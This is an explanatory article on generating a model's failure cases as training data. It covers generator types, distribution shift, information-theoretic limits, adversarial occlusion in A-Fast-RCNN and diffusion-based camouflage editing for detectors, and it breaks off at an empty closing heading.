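# Generating a Model's Failure Cases as Training Data, and the Risk of Training for the Wrong Distribution

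## Rare cases, learned generators and the retraining loop

To train a model to find pedestrians in camera images, engineers collect images, annotators label the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Unusual situations are scarce in any such collection, and models often fail on them. One remedy is failure-directed augmentation, in which a second model, the generator, produces new examples of the unusual situations. Engineers then retrain the first model on the examples that it gets wrong or that resemble cases it gets wrong.

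The target model is the model being repaired, which may be a classifier, a detector, a language model or a policy (a model that chooses the actions of a robot or vehicle). A generator is any model that has learned to produce new examples resembling its own training data. A failure case is a valid input, with a correct label, on which the target model gives the wrong output. Both conditions matter. For example, a meaningless image may also make a detector fail, but retraining on it does not help. Failure cases that share a describable cause form a failure mode.

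### How a good average hides failures

Standard training minimises an average. Given $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the procedure looks for the model $f$ with the smallest

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the output is from the label. Each example counts for $1/n$, so a situation that makes up one example in 500 has little pull on the result. Test scores are usually averages too, and the same failures disappear in them. To find them, engineers measure performance separately on slices, which are defined subsets of inputs such as pedestrians half hidden by a vehicle.

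Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, did this for a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The network found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 that a radiologist classed as cervical and 90.0% of the 38 classed as subtle. Rarity only partly explains such differences. In a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, images showing implanted hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the network did better on them than on abnormal cases overall, presumably because metal is easy to see. In a third, 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set came with a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and the network did much worse on patients without one, who are untreated and for whom a miss is most dangerous.

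So a slice worth repairing should be both rare and weak. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets a threshold for each. A slice is rare if it holds less than a fraction $\rho$ of the data, and it is a "bug" if accuracy on it is more than $\epsilon$ below the overall accuracy. The main experiments used $\rho = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. This value of $\epsilon$ is low, because on a slice of 600 images with accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point gap can easily be chance.

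An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete; no real detector supplied its numbers. A pedestrian detector has a training set of 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 are half hidden by a vehicle. In deployment, 1% of pedestrians are half hidden. The detector misses 5% of ordinary pedestrians and 40% of half-hidden ones, which gives an overall miss rate of

$$0.99 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 5.35\%.$$

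Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 535, and 40 of those are half hidden. If retraining halves the miss rate on half-hidden pedestrians, from 40% to 20%, the overall miss rate drops only from 5.35% to 5.15%. A rise from 5% to about 5.2% among ordinary pedestrians would cancel the gain, and anyone who watched only the overall rate would see no change.

### Training, generated and deployment distributions

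Three distributions matter here. The training distribution is the one that produced the real training examples. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the target model receives in use. The generated distribution is the distribution of synthetic examples left after all searching and filtering, so it differs from the generator's raw output. Engineers who keep only failures skew it on purpose.

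A distribution over inputs and labels factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label given that input. Either factor can change between training and deployment. The table below follows the formulas in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and adds pedestrian examples.

| Shift | Training | Deployment | Example |
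|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | More images come from night driving |
| Label | $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)\,q(y)$ | A larger share of images contains a pedestrian |
| Subpopulation | $\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(x,y)$ | $\sum_i \beta_i\,p_i(x,y)$ | Half-hidden pedestrians go from 0.2% to 1% |
| Concept | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | A new rule counts scooter riders as pedestrians |

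The invented detector faces a subpopulation shift, in which the same groups occur in different proportions but the correct answer for any given image doesn't change. If a test set kept the training proportions, the same detector would show an overall miss rate of 5.07% instead of 5.35%. The gap between groups can be much wider than that difference suggests. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications, trained a model to classify land use in satellite images from several continents. It reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, although the training data contained both. For such shifts, they typically judge a model by the group on which it performs worst.

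*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the standard correction for mismatched frequencies under covariate shift, which is to multiply each training example's loss by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training. Each half-hidden pedestrian then gets a weight of 1% / 0.2% = 5, and each ordinary one a weight slightly below 1. But reweighting adds no new examples, so the training set still has the same 200 half-hidden pedestrians, with the same vans and the same coats. And an input with zero probability in training would need an infinite weight. A generator can supply half-hidden pedestrians that the training set does not contain, within the limits of what it has learned.

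A generator can also produce images that don't match their labels, which reweighting cannot fix. If it draws a van that completely covers a pedestrian but the label is still "pedestrian", it has changed $p(y \mid x)$. A detector trained on enough of these images will report people behind vans where none are visible, and training on more will make it worse.

### Kinds of generator

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) formally sets out the idea behind all generators. The data are a finite sample from an unknown distribution $p_{\text{data}}$. Training uses this sample to adjust a network's parameters $\phi$ until the network's distribution $p_\phi$ is close to $p_{\text{data}}$ as estimated from the sample. New examples are then drawn from $p_\phi$. Types of generator differ in how they represent $p_\phi$ and how they draw from it.

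A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to a range of short numerical codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from a code. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that a new code drawn from that distribution decodes to a plausible image. The space of codes is called the latent space, and nearby codes usually decode to similar images. Yazdani, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Generative AI in Depth*, that VAE images tend to be blurry.

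A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One turns random codes into images, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. The images can be very realistic, but training is unstable and may end in mode collapse. This is a problem for generating rare cases because the output then covers only a few of the kinds of image in the training data.

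A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise that has been added to real images in many small steps. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes the noise step by step. A text prompt or a sketch of outlines can steer the result. Image quality is high, but the basic method needs hundreds or thousands of steps per sample.

A radiance field is a function that gives the colour and density at every point in space for every viewing direction. Engineers fit it to photographs, usually of a single scene. It can then produce images of the scene from camera positions that the photographs don't cover, which is called novel view synthesis.

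World models predict, usually as video, how a scene will develop given a series of actions. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) define such a model in *World Model for Robot Learning* as a probability distribution over a sequence of future states, given the present state, the actions taken and an instruction in words. They insist that the predicted future must not only be plausible but also change in the right way when the action changes, or it is of little use for training a robot.

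A language model generates text one piece at a time, each conditional on the pieces before it, so the probability of a whole text is the product $\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. Engineers steer the model with written instructions. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), for instance, the generator receives a description of a cluster of failures, one failed example and the feedback on that example, and has to write one new valid training example near the rule that the failures violate.

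### Hand-written augmentation

Engineers made artificial training examples long before learned generators existed. They flip, rotate or crop an image, change its brightness or add noise. Cutout blanks out a random square of the image. SMOTE is a method for datasets in which one class is scarce. It takes an example $x_i$ of the scarce class and one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them, $x_i + u(x_j - x_i)$, with $u$ between 0 and 1.

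A programmer chose each of these transformations, so its range is known in advance, and the common ones almost always preserve the label, as when a pedestrian is mirrored. But the variation is crude. Cutout hides part of a person behind a blank square, while the detector struggles with people partly hidden by vans, which have wheels, windows and shadows. A learned generator can draw the van, but its construction doesn't guarantee that the label still holds. One early attempt, listed in the survey by Yazdani and colleagues, was DAGAN, a GAN for data augmentation that Antoniou and colleagues introduced in 2017 and trained on handwritten characters and faces.

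More realistic variation is not necessarily more useful. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) compares a range of generative methods with AugMix, a hand-written method that blends several simple distortions of the same image. With very few real images to start from, the generated images did not consistently beat AugMix. The proposed explanation is that generated images that were correct and well aligned with the real data tended to be easier to classify than real images, so the classifier had little to learn from them. The finding concerns specialised domains with extremely little data and may not carry over to street scenes produced by a large generator. Still, it is a good reason to select generated examples by whether the target model fails on them, instead of adding whatever the generator produces.

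### The loop in five steps

For the pedestrian detector, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Generate candidate inputs, here street scenes in which a vehicle covers half of a pedestrian.
2. Find failures, by running the detector on the candidates and keeping those it gets wrong, or by searching the latent space for codes that lead to such images.
3. Check the labels. A person or another model confirms that part of the pedestrian is still visible and that the scene is possible.
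4. Mix the surviving examples with the real ones and retrain. The mixing weight, written $\lambda$, sets how much the generated examples count; it may be a factor on their loss or simply their share of the data.
5. Test the retrained detector on real half-hidden pedestrians that played no part in the earlier steps, and on ordinary pedestrians as well.

The first two steps can be reversed. Xu and colleagues found failures on real images first, then generated new images. Their task was to decide whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick, with 80,000 training and 20,000 validation images. For one network, a ResNet, the diagnosis linked failures to red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. A diffusion model then edited real training photographs to show those attributes while preserving the outlines and the label. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checked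 each result, and 70–80% passed. Adding 1,000 of these images raised accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69%. Adding 10,000 raised it to 91.71%, only 0.02 percentage points higher than with 1,000.

Identifying the model's real weak points seems to have mattered. For a different network, CLIP, red hair was rare but not a weak point, and adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on that slice by 0.81 points, which could be noise. Yellow hair was a real weak point, and adding yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on that slice by 5.14 points. However, Xu and colleagues measured the gains on the same validation images that they had used to find the weak slices. Some slices look weak partly by chance, and those will tend to improve after any retraining.

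Labels are harder to check when the data involves actions. *FailureGen* (2026) generates videos for training detectors that recognise when a robot has failed at its task, because recordings of rare failures are scarce. It transfers the motion from a recorded failure into the scene of a successful attempt and uses a world model to produce the video. In the new scene, the same motion may lead to a different failure or the robot may succeed, so the original label can't be reused without checking.

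The need for real cases in the last step predates these generators. *Dive into Deep Learning* has a story about an unnamed company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars with images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but was "a disaster" in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned the texture. An artefact is a trace like this one, which the generator leaves and real inputs lack. Relying on it raises the detector's score on a test set from the same source.

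## What a generator can add to the data it was trained on

The hypothetical detector's training set has 200 real images of half-hidden pedestrians. A generator trained on the same 100,000 pedestrians can produce a million more images, some of which will combine a coat, a van and a street that appear together in no real image. It isn't obvious why these images should help the detector, because the generator's output depends only on its training data and on random numbers, which contain no information about streets.

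A generator can add useful variation by interpolating between examples, by recombining factors that the data show separately, by using structure that its designers built in (such as 3D geometry), and by drawing on other data it was pretrained on. Only pretraining adds observations of the world. The other three extend the existing observations by assuming something, for instance that a car's appearance changes smoothly with the camera angle, and they help to the extent that the assumption is true.

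### The data processing inequality

Let $T$ be the true distribution, which nobody knows, $S$ the dataset drawn from it, and $G$ the samples from a generator fitted only to $S$. The mutual information $I(T;S)$ measures how much $S$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. The data processing inequality is

$$I(T;G) \le I(T;S),$$

so the generated samples carry no more information about the true distribution than the dataset does. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof for a trained model, and it works equally well for generated samples. The information that $S$ and $G$ jointly carry about $T$ splits in two ways:

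$$I(T;S,G) = I(T;S) + I(T;G \mid S) = I(T;G) + I(T;S \mid G).$$

Once $S$ is fixed, $G$ varies only with the random numbers, so $I(T;G \mid S) = 0$. By the chain rule, $I(T;G) = I(T;S) - I(T;S \mid G)$. Since $I(T;S \mid G)$ is never negative, $I(T;G)$ cannot exceed $I(T;S)$.

The proof fails if anything outside $S$ influences which samples are kept. If $V$ is an outside signal, such as the verdicts of a person who deletes impossible images, the bound rises to $I(T;S) + I(T;V \mid S)$. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), paediatric dermatologists approved or rejected generated images one by one. Training with the approved images worked better than training with real images alone or with real images plus the whole unfiltered pool. The largest gain was for patients with dark skin, but that group had only seven patients. Without an outside signal, a training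 loop can drift. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained an answer-grading model on its own earlier verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer of them each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them.

Selecting examples because the target model fails on them does not by itself raise the bound. If the target model also learned only from $S$, and the labels come from the generator's own instructions, the selection is one more computation on $S$. It can direct training towards a weakness, but any new facts about half-hidden pedestrians have to come from outside $S$.

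### Why samples from the same data can still help

The inequality limits what the data contain, but the target model may not have extracted all of it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation. By that measure, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since it started from the short rules of a game and used no human games, yet it reached superhuman play. A learner with limited computation can gain from data that someone else has already processed.

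The detector is such a learner. Its 200 images may be enough to show that legs below the edge of a van belong to a pedestrian, but those images make up 0.2% of the loss in standard training, and a large network can memorise them. Varied versions of the same scenes make memorising harder.

In *DiffAug*, Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023) obtained a gain of this sort without extra data. They added noise to training photographs, removed it with a single step of a diffusion model, and trained classifiers on both the results and the originals. For one network, accuracy on heavily corrupted test images rose from 17.87% to 20.87%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.15% to 75.95%. However, they also cite a study by Bansal and Grover that found no advantage in training on complete images from a diffusion model that was itself trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

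Physicists have measured how much a generator can add in simple cases. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, drew 100 points from a curve with two humps and trained a GAN on them. They divided the curve into intervals of equal probability and checked how closely the share of generated points in each interval matched the correct share. Ten thousand generated points were as accurate as 150 to 500 real ones, depending on how fine the intervals were. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) gives an example of such a gain in which the first 100 generated points carried as much information per point as the training data, and the next 900 together carried only as much as another 100 training points.

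This doesn't violate the inequality, because a histogram of 100 points is a poor summary of what those points show about a smooth curve. The GAN gives a better summary because its construction favours smooth curves. In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) describe this as trading variance for bias. The generator smooths out random quirks of the sample but adds systematic errors of its own. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion, and its output gave estimates as accurate as those from 2.5 to 5 times as much real simulation. The error stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds of generated data, but kept falling with more real simulation.

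These multiples come from simple curves and signals, so they are a poor guide to the size of any gain for street scenes. The pattern of where the gain occurs may carry over better. In a two-dimensional test by Butter and colleagues, the GAN improved on its training sample most in densely populated regions and less in the outer ones. *Calomplification* (2022) reports that, for simulated particle showers, smoothing did help in thinly populated areas at fine resolution but could not improve a global quantity such as an estimated mean. Smoothing seems to work for gaps that have data around them. A coat colour missing among the 200 pedestrians is probably such a gap, but a kind of obstruction unlike any in the data is not.

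### Interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose there are two photographs of a car, one from directly in front (0°) and one from 30° to the side. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, with two faint bonnets and four faint headlights, because the average mixes colours at fixed positions and the headlights move in the image when the camera moves.

A generator with a latent space can instead encode the photographs as $z_0$ and $z_{30}$ and decode the point halfway between them. If the latent space is good, the output is a plausible view from about 15°, with one bonnet in an intermediate position. To do this, the generator needs photographs of other cars from many angles, or geometry supplied by its designers, because it can't learn this from the two photographs alone.

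The choice of "halfway" matters too. In a latent space of $d$ dimensions with the usual bell-shaped distribution, nearly all codes lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. The straight-line midpoint of two unrelated codes is only about $\sqrt{d/2}$ away, or 71% as far, and training almost never covers that region when $d$ is large. Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead:

$$z(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,z_0 + \frac{\sin(t\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,z_{30},$$

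where $\omega$ is the angle between the codes and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. *Task Specific Adversarial Cost Function* (2016) compares the two methods on early GANs. Images near the ends of a straight path looked fine, and those towards the middle often failed. The arc gave more even steps, but some nonsensical images remained along it.

Even a convincing midpoint is only one of several possibilities. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) illustrates this with data simulated for a top quark mass of 173 GeV (a unit of particle mass) that were also consistent with 175 GeV. Smoothing the data cannot reveal which mass is right. Similarly, the 15° view of the car may or may not have glare on the windscreen.

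Generating the view from 180° is extrapolation, because neither photograph shows the back of the car. The generator fills it in from cars in general, probably with two tail lights and a number plate, but the photographs don't show whether this car has a bicycle rack or a dented boot. The image may still be useful for training a detector that only has to find cars, because almost any plausible back can be correctly labelled "car". But a model that has to recognise this particular car would be training on a guess with a definite label. Huang and colleagues similarly warn that a generator used to simulate molecular systems unlike those in its training data "can be confidently wrong".

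### Recombination and built-in structure

A training set may show pedestrians behind vans by day and pedestrians on open roads at night, but none behind vans at night. A generator that has learned lighting and obstruction as separate factors can combine them to produce the missing case. Ten kinds each of vehicle, clothing and lighting make 1,000 combinations. Two hundred images cover at most a fifth of these, though they may well include all 30 kinds.

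Each value still has to occur somewhere in the training data. For this reason, A-Fast-RCNN, which trains a detector with artificial obstructions, objects that sampling rare occlusions requires examples of them. The factors also have to combine without much interaction, but they often do interact, as when a van's headlights light up a pedestrian's legs at night.

Rewording captions is one way to recombine training data. Go (2025), in *Towards Continual Expansion of Data Coverage*, trained a language model to reword captions of real traffic images so that they described harder scenes, and a pretrained text-to-image model generated images from them. Adding five generated images with unchanged captions for each of 3,187 real images raised the detector's mean average precision (a detection score between 0 and 1) from 0.335 to 0.376. Adding a second batch raised it to 0.378 with unchanged captions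 and 0.381 with reworded ones, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. With a medium-sized detector, both versions scored 0.429. Most of the gain therefore came before any deliberate recombination. The language model had also learned to reword captions with the help of a separate, more varied set of real images, so the small extra gain can't be credited to recombination alone.

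The evidence for built-in geometry is stronger, though it comes from an unusually favourable case. A painting is flat, so the laws of perspective determine how it looks from any angle. *SynGallery* (2026) places catalogue photographs of paintings in virtual galleries and renders them from several viewpoints. With the number of training images fixed at 12,403, replacing all the photographs with renders raised a precision score for recognising paintings from 67.18 to 73.47. The renders add how a painting looks to a visitor standing to one side, which the geometry supplies without any examples, but they contain no new information about the painting itself.

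A car isn't flat, and geometry can't recover a side that no photograph shows. Symmetry can supply part of the missing side, since mirroring the view from 30° approximates the view from −30°, although the lettering on the number plate comes out reversed.

Game engines can add more, because programmers write the geometry and lighting by hand. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) contrasts engines, which can render situations that haven't occurred before, with GANs, which draw on learned statistical approximations. But an engine's errors come from its programmers, as with the single roadside texture that ruined the detector described earlier.

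### Concentration near the modes

Failures tend to lie far from the modes of a distribution, which are the peaks where the most typical examples lie. There is good evidence that diffusion models produce too few examples far from the modes.

In *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added noise to real images for up to 100 steps, had the model remove it, and trained classifiers on the output. Accuracy on real test images fell from 89.52% with real training images (0 steps) to 87.41% at 50 steps and 84.15% at 100 steps, where the training images were entirely generated.

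Visible flaws don't seem to explain the drop, because a classifier trained to tell the generated images from real ones was right only 56.15% of the time, close to guessing. Of the measures used, recall, the share of real images that lie within the region covered by generated ones, fell most clearly. A classifier trained on real images was also more confident on the generated images, which lay towards the middle of each class in its feature space and covered the edges thinly.

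Yamaguchi and Fukuda suggest a cause in the sampling procedure, in which each step replaces an image $x$ with roughly

$$x + \eta\,s(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi.$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $s(x)$ is the gradient of $\log p$ at $x$, and $\xi$ is fresh random noise. The gradient moves each sample towards more probable images, and the noise spreads the samples out again. If the gradient is exact, the steps are very small, and the process runs for long enough, these two effects balance and the samples follow $p$. The pull towards the modes therefore can't be the whole explanation, and errors in the learned gradient or steps that are too large presumably contribute.

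Newer generators have not solved the problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on images of 200 ImageNet classes generated by thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompt was just the class name, classifiers trained on newer models' images tended to be less accurate on real photographs, although the newer models followed prompts better. Many of the models that produced less accurate classifiers had high density and low coverage, meaning that their images clustered around some real images and left many others with no generated image nearby.

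Detailed captions raised coverage and accuracy, but each one described a real training image, so the captions brought in information about real variation. Besides concentration, the compression stage of these generators is also a problem. Passing real photographs through that stage alone cut accuracy from 73.0% to about 70%, and from 51.6% to about 37% when only fine detail remained. Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not test closed commercial models.

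It is less serious for a generator to produce a kind of case too rarely than to never produce it. Suppose half-hidden pedestrians make up 0.2% of the data but only 0.05% of the generator's output. A million samples still contain about 500 of them, and a search can find them. But if the generator never produces some kind of obstruction, more sampling won't help.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, turn this distinction into theorems. They assume that labels are equally correct in both distributions. If the generated distribution covers the real one, and no real input is too much rarer in the generated data, guarantees for ordinary training carry over to real inputs. If part of the real distribution is uncovered, low error on generated data does not limit the error on that part, unless there are limits on how abruptly the model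 and the correct answers can change. To show a worst case, they deliberately constructed a classifier with at most 0.5% error on generated images and 99.25% error on real ones. Among models trained in the ordinary way, errors on generated and real images rose and fell together.

### Generated images against retrieved ones

A pretrained generator draws on more data than the 200 pedestrians. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, was trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned images. The data processing inequality then applies to this larger pool, which is full of real photographs. Adding large numbers of generated images can improve a classifier, but Sastry and colleagues note that part of such gains may come from the size and quality of the generator's own training data. If so, one could search the pool for useful images instead of generating them.

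Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, made that comparison on five image recognition tasks. For each class, they either generated images with Stable Diffusion from written captions or retrieved images from LAION-2B by matching class names or by similarity. They filtered both sets in the same way, then used each to train further a model that had already learned from LAION-2B. The task of telling aircraft models apart showed the largest benefit from generated images:

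| Additional training images | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Retrieved images matched or beat an equal number of generated ones on every task, and on some tasks generated images lowered accuracy. Matching 15,000 retrieved images took 33 times as many generated ones. Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set also gave a worse result than using the retrieved set alone.

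To find out why, Geng and colleagues partly noised retrieved photographs and then denoised them with Stable Diffusion, which kept their content but added the generator's artefacts. On aircraft, any amount of this processing lowered accuracy. But even fairly heavily altered photographs were better training data than fully generated images, so errors in content also lower accuracy. For example, generated images of the Airbus A320, which has one engine on each wing, often showed the wrong number of engines or wheels.

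Later evidence mostly supports the finding, and the exceptions help explain it. Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the gap persists in newer generators, though they compared generated images with ImageNet photographs and did not repeat the retrieval test. Geng and colleagues cite a medical study in which images from a Stable Diffusion model adapted with real medical images outperformed images retrieved from LAION. The adaptation had given the generator relevant data that LAION lacked. In *SynGallery*, the renders outperformed the photographs they were made from because the geometry added viewpoints missing from the catalogue.

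Retrieval is harder for rare failures, and these tests hardly measure that difficulty. Aircraft names appear in captions, but few people who post a street photograph mention that a van hides half of a pedestrian. The pool may also contain no such image, and Geng and colleagues propose generating the compositions that are rare or absent in it. A team repairing the detector would therefore do well to search its stored driving footage first, using the detector's uncertain outputs as a guide, and then generate the combinations it doesn't find.

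## Generating new occlusions

Occlusions, in which one object hides part of another from the camera, have a long tail, with a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. *A-Fast-RCNN* (Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2017) gives the example that other cars often hide a car in a parking garage, but an air conditioner hardly ever does. Stored driving footage will contain more examples of pedestrians half hidden by parked vans, but probably none of a pedestrian behind a sofa that two people are carrying across the road.

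Occlusions have a long tail of rare kinds because each one combines many factors, such as the object in front, the gaps in that object and the part of the pedestrian it covers. Suppose 300 kinds of occluder each account for one in 1,000 half-hidden pedestrians, or 30% in total. The chance that a given kind is missing from 200 random images of half-hidden pedestrians is $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, so a training set of that size would miss about 246 of the 300. With 400 images, about 201 would still be missing.

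### An adversary that blanks features

Wang and colleagues changed the detector's internal features instead of generating images. They objected that an image generator needs examples of rare occlusions, and they considered pixels much harder to produce than feature changes. This was reasonable in 2017, when image generators were far weaker than today's.

Their detector, Fast R-CNN, turns an image into a feature map, a coarse grid whose cells each hold numbers describing one part of the image. For every region that may contain an object, it cuts out the matching part of the map and resizes it to a grid of fixed size. In one version, this grid has 6 × 6 cells with 256 numbers each. Further layers use the grid to predict a class and a bounding box.

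A second network, the adversary, receives the same grid and scores each cell by how much the detector seems to depend on it. The training procedure then sets a third of the cells to zero to imitate an occlusion. In a 6 × 6 grid, it picks these 12 cells at random from the 18 with the highest scores, so the occlusions vary.

The two networks have opposed losses. Let $X$ be the features of a region, $C$ its correct class, $L$ its correct box, and $\mathcal{A}(X)$ the features after blanking. The detector $\mathcal{F}$ outputs a class $\mathcal{F}_c$ and a box $\mathcal{F}_l$. Its loss is

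$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{F}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\mathcal{F}_c(X), C) + [C \neq \text{background}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}(\mathcal{F}_l(X), L),$$

where the bracket is 1 for objects and 0 for background, and $\mathcal{A}(X)$ replaces $X$ in some of the training examples. The adversary's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\mathcal{F}_c(\mathcal{A}(X)), C).$$

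If the detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, its classification loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. A mask that lowers the probability to 0.2 raises that loss to 1.61 and lowers the adversary's loss from −0.11 to −1.61.

Wang and colleagues found that they needed to train the adversary separately first. They trained the detector alone for 10,000 steps and then froze it. They slid a window, a third of the grid's width and height, over each object's feature grid, blanking the cells under it and recording the classification loss at each position. They used the position with the highest loss as the target mask and trained the adversary for 10,000 steps to predict these masks.

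The two networks trained together only after this stage. Turning scores into a mask of zeros and ones breaks the gradient, so $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$ could not train the adversary directly. Instead, the procedure kept the masks that sharply lowered the detector's score and used them as new targets for the adversary. Each training step used two images and left one unmodified so that the detector would not overfit to blanked features.

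Another adversary rotated the features. Wang and colleagues had to limit its rotations to 10° in either direction because it could otherwise easily turn objects upside down, which in most cases makes them hardest to recognise. Even with this limit, an adversary that chose a single angle often chose the largest one allowed, so they split the features into four groups and had it choose an angle for each. Any search that rewards only failure favours extreme cases like these. An adversary free to place vans anywhere would soon cover the whole pedestrian. The adversary that blanks cells in feature space can't do the equivalent because it may blank at most one third of them.

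With both adversaries, mean average precision (mAP, here on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 69.1 to 71.4 on VOC 2007, a standard set of everyday photographs, and from 66.4 to 69.0 on VOC 2012. Blanking alone gave 1.9 of the 2.3 points on VOC 2007. Tests with a smaller network compared several ways of choosing what to blank:

| Blanking during training | mAP on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0 |
| Random cells | 57.3 |
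| Pretrained adversary, then frozen | 57.5 |
| Hardest window, found by trying them all | 57.7 |
| Adversary trained with the detector | 58.5 |

The differences of a few tenths may be noise. The larger difference in the last row suggests that masks should target the detector's current weaknesses, because a frozen adversary keeps producing masks for weaknesses that training may already have fixed.

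These scores cover the complete test sets, so they don't show how much of the gain came from occluded objects. Selecting the hardest real examples, with no artificial occlusion, did about as well as the adversarial method. It scored lower on VOC 2007 (69.9) and higher on VOC 2012 (69.8).

### Adding occluders with an image editor

Diffusion models that edit photographs from written instructions have weakened the case against generating pixels. Their pretraining data already include many images of leaves, nets and vans, though not necessarily in front of the object to be occluded. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used two such editors, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles.

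The 360 real training images, 24 for each of 15 vehicle types, showed no camouflage. The editors produced 1,080 versions camouflaged with foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering that changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline. The camouflaged test set had 303 real photographs: 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multi-spectral camouflage. The vehicles were mostly large and close to the camera, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

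As a simple alternative, Stein and colleagues drew parallel black bars over 20–40% of each training image. They also adapted Qwen to each kind of camouflage, using 14 to 37 pairs of images. Because nobody had photographed the same vehicles with and without camouflage, they used Qwen to remove the camouflage from real photographs and then trained it to put the camouflage back. The detector never trained on these real camouflaged photographs. The table gives mean mAP over three runs.

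| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% edited by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 25% edited by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 25% edited by adapted Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
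| 50% edited by adapted Qwen | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Unadapted Qwen raised the score by 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting. Scores on uncamouflaged vehicles showed no clear drop, staying between 85.6 and 87.7, which is within the variation between runs.

With training images from either unadapted editor, the detector scored lower on multi-spectral camouflage than the one trained only on real images. Stein and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, since general image collections contain plenty of foliage but little of this specialised material. After Qwen was adapted with just 14 pairs, editing half the training images produced a gain of 4.4 points. Black bars on the same share of images reached 77.3 but varied widely between runs, so the adapted editor's advantage over them is uncertain. Adapted Qwen at that share also scored 5 points lower on camouflage overall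 than unadapted Qwen.

The gains for foliage and netting are large compared with the variation between runs, and the test photographs are real. But the study used one detector and a small test set. It had no camouflaged validation images, and the 25% share was judged best by its results on the test photographs, so the exact figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Realistic occluders against plain masks

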